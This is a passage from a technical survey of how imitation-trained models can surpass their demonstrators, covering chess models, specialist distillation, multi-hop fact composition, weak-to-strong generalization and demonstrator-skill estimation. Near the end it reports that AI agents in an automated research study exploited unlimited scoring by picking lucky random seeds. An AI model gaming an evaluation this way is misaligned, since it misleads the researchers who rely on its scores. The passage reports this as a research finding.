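The limit here seems to be how well the models copy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2044 for the ChessBench model with 9 million parameters, 2257 for the one with 136 million, and 2299 for the one with 270 million. (This Chessformer is unrelated to the ChessFormer of Zhang and colleagues.) The smallest of these models is far stronger than the 50-million-parameter ChessFormer models, so the number of parameters alone can't explain why those stopped at about 1500. The ChessBench models also have the advantages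 of getting a direct description of the board and evaluating every legal move separately.

Monroe and colleagues trained their network design separately on human games and on engine games, which makes the teacher's influence easier to see. Training on human games produced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same test. They report no playing rating for Maia-3. A larger version, trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, reached a rating of 2374 by playing its most likely move. They found that the choice of network behind Leela's games made almost no difference to the student's strength, and suggest that the teacher's strength matters far more.

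Maia-3's better predictions of human moves don't imply stronger play, since some of the improvement may come from predicting common blunders. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input, so it can imitate players of different strengths.

### Fewer errors, but no new ideas

Zhang and colleagues present their result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning. The method makes discoveries unlikely, because near temperature 0 the model plays the move it predicts a weak player would make. It can find the right move in a position that no one in the data has faced by generalizing from similar positions, but it is unlikely to play an excellent move that almost all the players in the data would overlook.

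DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It learned only from the rules and the results of games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. The imitation network was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours.

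Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach, can be roughly compared with Maia. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games against itself are enough to take Leela from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 on its own scale. Each Maia learned from the same number of human games. The strongest Leela they tested matched human moves at most 46% of the time, while every Maia they compared exceeded 50% at its best level.

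## Combining what different demonstrators know

In the voting explanation for the chess results, the players are interchangeable. They all attempt the same task and make scattered mistakes. But people who write text also differ in what they know. A lawyer and a doctor may be equally careful but reliable on different questions, so a model trained on text from both has other ways to outperform either one.

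Abreu and colleagues sort the ways past the best demonstrator into three modes. Each gives up a different premise of the argument for a ceiling:

| Mode | The data | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | All sources cover the same questions and make different errors | The clone samples from the learned distribution |
| Selection | Each source speaks mostly about what it knows | All sources supply equal shares in every situation |
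| Generalization | No source answers the test questions, but several hold parts of the answers | The clone only faces situations that the data covers |

Denoising is the voting effect. Selection needs at least one source who knows the answer and supplies much of the data on that question. In generalization, no source knows the answer, but it follows from things that different sources know. For example, a cryptographer and a lawyer might reason together about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

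### A lawyer and a doctor

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of legal and medical questions. The lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 30% on medicine, and the doctor the reverse, so each averages 60%. Each also supplies 90% of the training data in their own field. A clone that samples its answers, with no lowered temperature, copies the lawyer on nine legal questions out of ten and the doctor on the tenth. Its accuracy on law is

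$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$$

By symmetry it is also 84% on medicine. The clone beats both experts by 24 points without knowing who wrote what.

If each expert supplies a share $q$ of the data in their own field, the clone's accuracy is $0.3 + 0.6q$. Equal shares ($q = 0.5$) give 60%, the average that Proposition 1 predicts. Accuracy is higher if each expert supplies more than half the data in their own field. It is lower if they supply less than half, as in the earlier example of the warehouse with two halls.

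With sampling, the clone can at best match the better expert on each question, so selection alone can't take it above 90% here. Lowering the temperature reduces the remaining errors only if they are random slips rather than the result of the experts' fixed false beliefs.

### When selection works

Abreu and colleagues analyze the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_a(x)$ for the average reward of expert $a$ on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ for the share of the data on that question that comes from $a$. Their Theorem 2.1 says that a sampling clone can outperform both experts only if

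$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\,(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\right] > 0$$

Roughly, the better expert on a question should tend to supply more of the data on it.

The proof compares the clone with one expert at a time. The clone differs from $a$ only when it copies $b$, so its lead over $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[g_b(x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))\right]$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the clone's lead over $b$. If the clone outperforms both experts, both leads are positive, so their sum, the expression in the theorem, is positive too. In the lawyer and doctor example, each lead is 0.24 and the sum is 0.48.

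The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a positive sum doesn't guarantee that both leads are positive. Suppose $a$ is right 90% of the time on everything, $b$ is right 50% of the time, and $a$ supplies 80% of the data. The expression is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, which is positive. But the clone is right 82% of the time, which is worse than $a$, because any copying of $b$ lowers its accuracy.

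The same thing can happen with real specialists if one of them is a good all-rounder. For example, the lawyer might be right 80% of the time on medicine, which raises the lawyer's average to 85%, while the doctor's accuracy stays the same. If each supplies 90% of the data in their own field, the clone averages 86.5% and beats both. If each supplies 80%, the clone averages 83% and loses to the lawyer, although the theorem's expression is still positive at 0.21. To know whether the clone beats both, one has to check its lead over each separately.

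### Simulated experts who keep to their field

Abreu and colleagues tested the three modes on a network of 54,500 facts about roughly 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities. The network has the structure of real data from Wikidata, but a language model generated the names, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Each simulated expert draws on a version of the network with some false facts, and writes paragraphs of plain sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The trained model then has to complete such sentences correctly.

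The earlier voting result, over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, came from this network. For selection, the researchers divided the network into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a level of knowledge $s$ in each topic, between 0 and 1. When a fact comes up, the expert writes it down with probability

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, experts never write about a topic they know nothing about. At $\alpha = 0.8$, they still write down a fifth of the facts that come up in such a topic. The experts knew only 1% of the network in one set of runs and 10% in another. In both, the model's accuracy rose with $\alpha$ and was near-perfect when there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their fields.

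Selection alone can't fully explain this result. An expert who knows 1% of the network perfectly and has everything else wrong writes only true sentences at $\alpha = 1$, but about 95% of that expert's sentences are false at $\alpha = 0.8$. A clone that sampled from many such experts would be right about 5% of the time, which is better than each expert's 1% but still very poor. Much higher accuracy has to come from voting, which works if the false answers differ from one expert to the next.

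This matters because Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but describe no step that gives their simulated non-experts the same false beliefs. If everyone who didn't know a fact gave the same wrong answer, the right answer would be the most common one only for $\alpha$ above about 0.99 when experts know 1% of the network, or about 0.89 when they know 10%. Selection can therefore overcome shared errors, but only if people rarely answer when they don't know.

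The formula also assumes a link between knowing about a topic and writing about it. The experiment shows what happens when that link exists, but it can't show how strong the link is in human writing. The people who write most about a topic may not be reliable on it, as with astrologers, who write most of what is written about astrology.

### Specialist models as teachers

Some developers of language models now do something similar on real tasks, with specialist models in place of human experts. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other domains, had each one write training data for its own domain, and trained a single model on the combined data. DeepSeek-AI reports that models trained on such data perform only marginally below each specialist in its domain. Because each specialist supplies all the data for its domain,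 this is a pure case of selection, and a perfect clone would match the best teacher in every domain.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines its specialists by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and a specialist supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next word. This gives the student more than recordings do, because the specialist's feedback covers the situations that the student's own answers lead to.

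Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, used this method to combine four specialists that work with images and text, and tested every model in every field:

| Model | Science and mathematics | Questions about images | Documents | Physical surroundings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science specialist | 72.9 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 51.5 | 66.0 |
| Image specialist | 63.1 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 |
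| Document specialist | 60.5 | 59.3 | 78.3 | 50.3 | 62.1 |
| Surroundings specialist | 50.6 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 56.0 | 59.3 |
| Student, from the base model | 68.2 | 61.4 | 75.3 | 50.4 | 63.8 |
| Student, from merged specialists | 70.1 | 64.0 | 77.2 | 55.0 | 66.6 |

The last student scores lower than each specialist in that specialist's own field, but its average across fields is higher than any specialist's. With more training, its average rose to 67.6. Using the best specialist for each field would give an average of 68.4.

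The student's starting point made the difference. The successful student started from the average of the four specialists' weights (the numbers a network learns in training), which scored 65.0 before any distillation. The student that started from the original base model learned from the same teachers on the same questions, but it never scored above 65.6, so it didn't beat the science specialist. The teachers' outputs in principle contained everything it needed, but it didn't copy them well enough.

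Learning from fixed recordings is harder still. In a larger experiment with five specialists, Chang and colleagues trained two students, both starting from merged weights. One learned from answers the teachers had written in advance and averaged 68.6, barely above the best specialist's 68.4. The other learned from feedback on its own answers and averaged 69.8. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used six specialists that had moved much further from their shared starting model. Training on the specialists' recorded answers recovered only 11% to 24% of their average improvement over that model, depending on the method. A more elaborate procedure, in which the student wrote its own answers, recovered 97%.

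Sending each question to the right teacher may not be enough either. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, because feedback on following instructions varied much more than feedback on mathematics and dominated training. Rescaling the feedback in each field helped.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), selecting among teachers was not enough to surpass the best one in each field. A student of four specialists quickly approached their average score and then stopped improving. A student that also received rewards for correct answers from an automatic checker surpassed the relevant specialist on all four tasks.

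### Joining facts that nobody holds together

Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Voting or selection can't produce the answer, because nobody in the data gives it.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a model might still learn to answer it, if training favors simple solutions. A model can memorize the answer to each two-step question in its training data, or it can store single facts and look up two in a row. Memorizing takes one entry per question. Composing takes one entry per single fact, plus some fixed cost $\kappa$ for the machinery. With $|D|$ different two-step questions and $|F|$ single facts, composing is the simpler solution when

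$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

Two-step questions can outnumber the facts needed to answer them. If four facts lead to a place (say, four people who died there) and four lead on from it (its ruler, its language and so on), those eight facts make 16 two-step questions. If two experts each know a different half of each set of four, each can answer only four of the questions. The other eight require one fact from each expert, so neither can answer them and they can't appear in the training data.

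In the experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters learned single facts from experts who made no errors, along with up to 80,000 two-step answers that each stayed within one expert's field. Its accuracy on questions that crossed fields rose steadily with the number of two-step examples and reached 34% with all 80,000. Shortcuts such as giving the most common answer for the second relation would score 20%. The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so its errors came mostly from failing to combine facts it knew.

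The simplicity argument doesn't predict this. The network has 54,500 facts, so with 80,000 examples, composing should already be simpler than memorizing unless $\kappa$ is very large. A model that had switched to composing would get nearly everything right. The slow climb to 34% looks more like a model learning to combine some facts but not others. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy only to 37%.

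Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Asked who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, the model first writes "Galadron Abyss" and then the ruler's name. One expert in the training data has answered where Glimmerhold died, and another has answered who governs Galadron Abyss. The model therefore never has to answer a question that nobody in the data could answer, and generalization is reduced to two steps of selection. Accuracy is still well below the model's near-perfect recall of single facts, so this reduction is imperfect.

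### Invented facts and real ones

Even 34% is high compared with results from other experiments with invented facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 made-up people and added two-step statements about only some of them. The models correctly answered up to 78% of new two-step questions about those people, but at most 2% about everyone else, whichever of nine formats the researchers tried. Abreu and colleagues' model may have done better because, in their experiment, a place that links two fields could also appear in two-step examples within one field.

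The network's design seems to be part of the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions when no two-step training example contained the linking entity. They then built a network that runs twice and passes the linking entity to the second run as if it were a word in the text, which is close to what written reasoning does. Two of the network's three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer, but their accuracy rose and then declined when they had to predict every word.

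Tests that use invented facts may also understate what models can do. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four language models, including GPT-4o. Without writing out their reasoning, the models did no better than chance at combining two invented facts they had learned separately. But a model taught that a fictional Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favorite language, because it already knew from ordinary text who created Python. Facts that a model learns from a few templates late in training may be harder to combine than facts it has seen in many contexts.

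Tests on real facts have the opposite weakness, since a model can seem to combine facts when it doesn't. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "the United States" only because her name and that country often appear together.

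Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tried to rule this out by asking about unlikely combinations of facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year found by adding 1900 to Texas's number of seats in the House of Representatives. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The two newer models did best when the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which apparently let them do more computation before answering. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, asked three large open models only about facts that each model had shown it knew. The models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time. They always succeeded when the prompt stated the facts, even with invented names and decoys mixed in.

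Recent models can therefore combine separate facts from human text, though they do so unreliably in a single step and much better once the facts are written out. These tests don't show that the models outperform everyone they learned from, because one person may know both facts. Still, few people could answer Greenblatt's questions from memory, and probably nobody had written down the answers to most of them. Researchers can guarantee that nobody in the data knows both facts by using invented ones.

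## Students that do not learn their teachers' errors

Voting and selection both need some variety in the data. An imitator can also outperform a single teacher who makes the same mistakes every time, if it doesn't learn those mistakes. This requires dropping the assumption that the imitator fits its demonstrations perfectly.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 sentences as positive or negative in tone and gets 200 wrong. The teacher would make the same errors if it labeled the sentences again, because they depend on a complicated combination of word order, punctuation and length. The student can learn only simple rules. The correct rule, which is to go by the tone, matches 80% of the teacher's labels, and no other simple rule matches as many, so the student learns it. The student then labels all 1,000 sentences correctly, including the 200 that the teacher got wrong.

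Now suppose 20% of the sentences are long, and the teacher is wrong about all of them. Going by the tone but reversing the answer for long sentences is also a simple rule, and it matches every label. A student that learns this rule scores 80%, the same as the teacher.

The first student corrects the teacher's 200 errors by applying what it learned from the other 800 sentences. Voting can't explain this, because there is only one teacher, and lowering the temperature of a perfect copy would leave all 200 errors in place. The student's limits help only because the true rule is simpler than the errors. If the true rule involved recognizing sarcasm, a student that couldn't learn this would get sarcastic sentences wrong even if the teacher had labeled them correctly.

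### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with language models at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

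$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.) The tasks were 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, which here means predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

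| Task | Share recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the replies themselves, without the ratings |

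Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. They still copied some errors, since their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

The confidence loss encourages the student to trust its own answers. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture of that label and the student's current best guess:

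$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{teacher's label} + \alpha\,\text{student's guess}$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 but the student guesses "negative", the target probability of "positive" is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, so training pushes the student away from the teacher's answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, whose guesses are less reliable.

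### Which errors the student picks up

Burns and colleagues also varied the errors while keeping their number the same. In one experiment, teacher and student were simple classifiers that used the internal features of the same language model. The student had access to every feature the teacher used, so it could copy the teacher exactly, and it hardly improved on it. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they made copying trivial by adding the teacher's answer to every question. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

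Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain these differences by looking at similar cases. Their example is a crude teacher that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. This teacher wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" as positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A student that represents the two phrases as nearly the same can't easily reproduce both labels. If the teacher labels most texts like these correctly, copying its error would lower the student's overall agreement with it.

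A student that only counts words can copy the teacher perfectly by giving all the weight to "incredible" and "horrible". Lang and colleagues found that a student using a pretrained network's representation of whole sentences did better than the teacher's labels, and did reasonably well on texts the teacher had skipped.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the improvement to how much student and teacher disagree. Write $E_S$ and $E_T$ for the student's and the teacher's mean squared error, and $D$ for the mean squared difference between their answers. Under certain assumptions,

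$$E_S \le E_T - D$$

so the student improves by at least the amount of the disagreement.

For example, suppose two crates weigh 10 kilograms each, and the teacher always says 12 for the red one and 9 for the blue one. The student can't see color, so it has to give both the same weight, and 10.5 fits the teacher's answers best. The teacher's mean squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher is 2.25. The student's mean squared error is 0.25, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement. The student doesn't learn the part of the teacher's error that depends on color, but it does learn the average overestimate of half a kilogram.

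The proof is geometric. The student's answer is the point closest to the teacher's answer in the set of answers the student can learn. If the true answer is in that set, and the set is convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its members), the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

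This result depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. If the crates weigh 12 and 9 kilograms, the disagreement is still 2.25, but the teacher is perfect and the student is wrong. Charikar and colleagues add an error term for students that can only come close to the truth, and in their experiments the improvement roughly matched the disagreement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) extends it to students that are not the closest possible fit. Disagreement is a useful sign of improvement only if there is some reason to think that the student can represent the truth better than it can represent the teacher's errors.

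Even a student that represents the task better than its teacher can fail to outperform it if the data contain misleading patterns. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Their teacher confuses the animal with the background, while the student separates the two better. If unusual backgrounds are as common in the teacher's training data as in the pictures it labels for the student, the student outperforms the teacher given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results across ten pairs of models.

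### Longer training brings errors back

With unlimited data and enough capacity, a student that minimizes its disagreement with the teacher eventually copies the teacher perfectly and recovers none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen in reward modeling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once, so it was learning the teacher's errors and not just memorizing repeated examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that moment required correct labels, which someone who depends on a weak teacher wouldn't have. Stopping when agreement with the teacher peaked gave only about a third of the benefit.

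Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze the timing in a simple network. The teacher has few neurons, and its only errors come from its small size. The student has unlimited neurons and starts from zero. One can break the teacher's answers down into components that the student learns at different speeds. After training for time $t$, the student has learned a share

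$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of a component with speed $\psi$. Suppose the truth has speed 1 and the teacher's error has speed 0.01. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At $t = 500$, it has learned over 99% of both. This student could represent every error from the start, so only the stopping time protects it.

They also find a limit to the gain. If errors are scaled so that an untrained student's is 1, a trained student's error can't fall below the square of its teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Students come close to this limit on some tasks. On others they fall short, because they learn parts of the truth at different speeds and no single time to stop training suits every part.

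*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) contains a similar result for classification. With plenty of data, a student that stops training at the right time gives the correct answer even for the training examples that the teacher mislabeled.

It is less clear what happens as students become much more capable. The LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) notes that copying a weaker system exactly can be surprisingly hard, just as emulating an old game console takes far more computing power than the console had. But it expects that a strong enough student with enough data will eventually copy the teacher, and it suggests limiting the total influence of the teacher's labels. The larger students in the OpenAI experiments copied fewer errors, but Burns and colleagues doubt that this will continue when the teachers are people, because models trained on human text may become very good at predicting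 what people would say, including their mistakes.

### What the student already knew

The main objection to calling this "learning from a weak teacher" is that the student learned most of what it knows in pretraining, so the teacher only shows it which task to do. Burns and colleagues largely agree. They describe the teacher as drawing out abilities the student already has, and say the student's pretraining data probably included questions like those in their tests. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples often worked about as well as further training.

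The chess results fit this objection too. The pretraining data included only games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had seen much better chess than their weakest teachers could play. Beating the teacher is therefore not enough for transcendence, which requires beating everyone whose games or writing the student learned from. Some students of very weak teachers also solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without any training on puzzles.

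Burns and colleagues reply with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 60.7%, recovering 58% of its gap, and another reached 64.2%, recovering 42%. These students can't have been recalling someone else's better labels. They did have prior knowledge of which images resemble each other, but it came from the images themselves rather than from a better demonstrator.

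Oliveira and Paquette's student beats its teacher without pretraining, so pretraining isn't always necessary, but it seems to matter a great deal for language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained 471 snapshots of the language models Pythia and OLMo, taken at different stages of pretraining, on a smaller model's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest snapshots didn't beat the teacher. Later ones did, by a margin that eventually leveled off. They also prove that on some hard tasks, a student starting from random weights can't learn enough to beat the teacher, even from correct labels. This is compatible with Oliveira and Paquette's theoretical result because the tasks differ. An untrained student can outperform its teacher if it learns the truth faster than the errors, but on a harder task it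 may need pretraining to learn the truth at all.

The teacher and student can also contribute different features. In one of the models that Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyze in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student learns easy, task-specific features from the teacher and combines them with harder features from its own pretraining that the teacher couldn't learn.

Recent methods use the student's knowledge more deliberately. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 97% within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, looks without using labels for a pattern in the student's internal representations that separates better replies from worse ones. It then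 gives less weight to training examples where the teacher's label contradicts that pattern.

The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents exploited this by picking lucky random seeds. New tasks are therefore a better test. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's own untrained guesses were much weaker. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They think this was mainly because the model's initial preferences between replies, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the teacher's labels.

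## Estimating the skill of each demonstrator

A learner with a single weak demonstrator can correct that demonstrator only from its own knowledge. If it has several demonstrators and knows who produced each demonstration, it can also compare the demonstrators with one another. Even without being told who is skilled, it can give less weight to demonstrators who often disagree with the others, since they are probably making mistakes.

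### Doctors who disagree

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to estimate how often each observer makes errors without knowing the true answers. The method was developed for patients' medical records and alternates between two steps. One step estimates how probable each answer is for each patient, based on the observers' answers and their estimated reliability. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate each observer's reliability. Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes both steps for a modern version.

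Suppose that one doctor currently seems to be right 95% of the time and two others 60%, on a question where yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The reliable doctor says yes and the other two say no. If their errors are independent, the odds in favor of yes are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 8.4$$

so the answer is yes with a probability of 89%, although a majority vote would say no. For questions with more than two answers, the method keeps a table for each observer, with the probability of every response given every true answer. Even a doctor who regularly calls moderate cases severe is then informative, because the table shows what "severe" means coming from that doctor.

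Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that demonstrators may not visit the same situations, whereas the doctors all judge the same patients. In the warehouse, a driver who takes a wrong turn then records squares that better drivers never reach, so there is nobody to compare that driver with on those squares. There may also be no single right action, since the best policy can include some variation.

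### Expertise that depends on the situation

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, gets around the missing overlap by assuming that situations have skills in common. It gives each situation $s$ a short list of numbers, $f(s)$, for how much each skill matters there, and each demonstrator $i$ a list of the same length, $\omega_i$, for how good they are at each skill. Nobody has to say what the skills are, because training finds whatever numbers fit. The demonstrator's expertise level in that situation is

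$$e_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}$$

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With $n$ possible actions and a best policy $\pi^*$, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

$$p_i(a|s) = e_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s) + \frac{1-e_i(s)}{n}$$

Under this model, the demonstrator follows the best policy some of the time and otherwise acts at random. In the paper's example, a situation requires only the second of two skills, and one demonstrator's numbers for the two skills are 50 and −1.79. The 50 therefore adds nothing to the sum, which is −1.79 and gives an expertise level of about 0.14. Where the best policy takes three actions with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, this demonstrator takes them with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. For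 continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, a low expertise level widens the spread of the actions instead.

Training adjusts the policy and both kinds of list together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. Afterwards, the imitator uses only the policy. If every expertise level is set to 1, the method is the same as ordinary behavioral cloning.

Suppose two drivers, Ana and Ben, each pass the same junction 100 times. Ana goes east 90 times and north 10 times, and Ben goes east 60 times and north 40 times. Plain cloning ignores the names and goes east with probability 0.75. The log-probability of all 200 actions under this policy is

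$$150 \ln 0.75 + 50 \ln 0.25 \approx -112.5$$

ILEED can instead suppose that the best policy always goes east, and that Ana's expertise level is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Ana should then go east with probability 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, and Ben with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, which matches their recordings. The log-probability rises to

$$90 \ln 0.9 + 10 \ln 0.1 + 60 \ln 0.6 + 40 \ln 0.4 \approx -99.8$$

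This makes the recordings about 300,000 times as probable as cloning does. The resulting policy always goes east, which neither driver did, so it outperforms both if east is the right way. But ILEED infers skill from agreement among drivers, so if most of them share a bad habit, it will give a low expertise level to the one driver without the habit.

### Sharp policies and blurred ones

Another explanation fits these recordings equally well. Perhaps the best policy goes east only 90% of the time, Ana follows it perfectly, and Ben has an expertise level of 0.25. Ben then goes east with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, as before. No amount of data from this junction can distinguish a more deterministic policy with less skilled drivers from a more random policy with more skilled ones. The more random policy is Ana's own, so an imitator that learned it and sampled its actions would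 only tie with the best demonstrator.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that other situations can settle the question. To blur the policy at a junction, the model has to raise every driver's expertise level there by the same factor. It can do this freely if the junction requires a skill that matters nowhere else. But if the junction requires both steering and planning, while some other places require only steering and others only planning, a driver's level at the junction follows from their levels elsewhere. For example, if a driver's level is 0.5 where only steering matters and 0.8 where only planning matters, the formula gives 0.8 at the junction.

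The model could still change the levels in the other places to make a blurred policy fit. This may be easy with a single driver, but the same factors have to work for all the drivers. If no set of factors does, which becomes more likely as the number of drivers grows, only the true policy fits the data. The proof assumes that every demonstrator visits every situation and that the model already has the right numbers for the situations, which in practice it has to learn.

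The ambiguity matters less if the imitator always takes the most likely action, which is east under both the sharp and the blurred policy. If errors are as random as ILEED assumes and data is unlimited, low-temperature cloning finds the same favorite actions without knowing who gave each demonstration, by the reasoning behind Proposition 3. Names should help most when the best policy is to vary actions deliberately or when data is scarce. With scarce data, a few recordings from a skilled driver can outweigh many from a careless one.

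### Where ILEED beats the best demonstrator

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. They trained a program to solve each puzzle and created demonstrators by mixing random actions into its behavior. In one experiment, one demonstrator followed the program 99% of the time and nine others followed it 1% of the time. On a puzzle with obstacles to avoid, ILEED scored 0.91 and the plain clone scored 0.18. The program scored 0.95 on its own and 0.94 with a tenth of its actions replaced by random ones, so ILEED did not beat the one good demonstrator.

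A separate experiment measured how often ILEED beats the best demonstrator. Each of 100 trials used ten new demonstrators, with up to half of their behavior random. The researchers trained ILEED 20 times per trial and kept the version that made the data most probable. It beat the best demonstrator in every trial on an empty grid, in 95% of trials on a grid with lava, in 29% with obstacles, and in none on a puzzle that involved unlocking doors.

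The clearest gains came from combining specialists. Three demonstrators each followed the trained program on one puzzle and mostly acted at random on two others. They supplied equal amounts of data, so a clone that samples couldn't gain from specialists recording mostly what they do well. The columns show how often the demonstrators followed the program outside their specialty, and the scores are averages over the three puzzles:

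| Policy | 1% of the time | 20% of the time | 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstrator | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Plain clone | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
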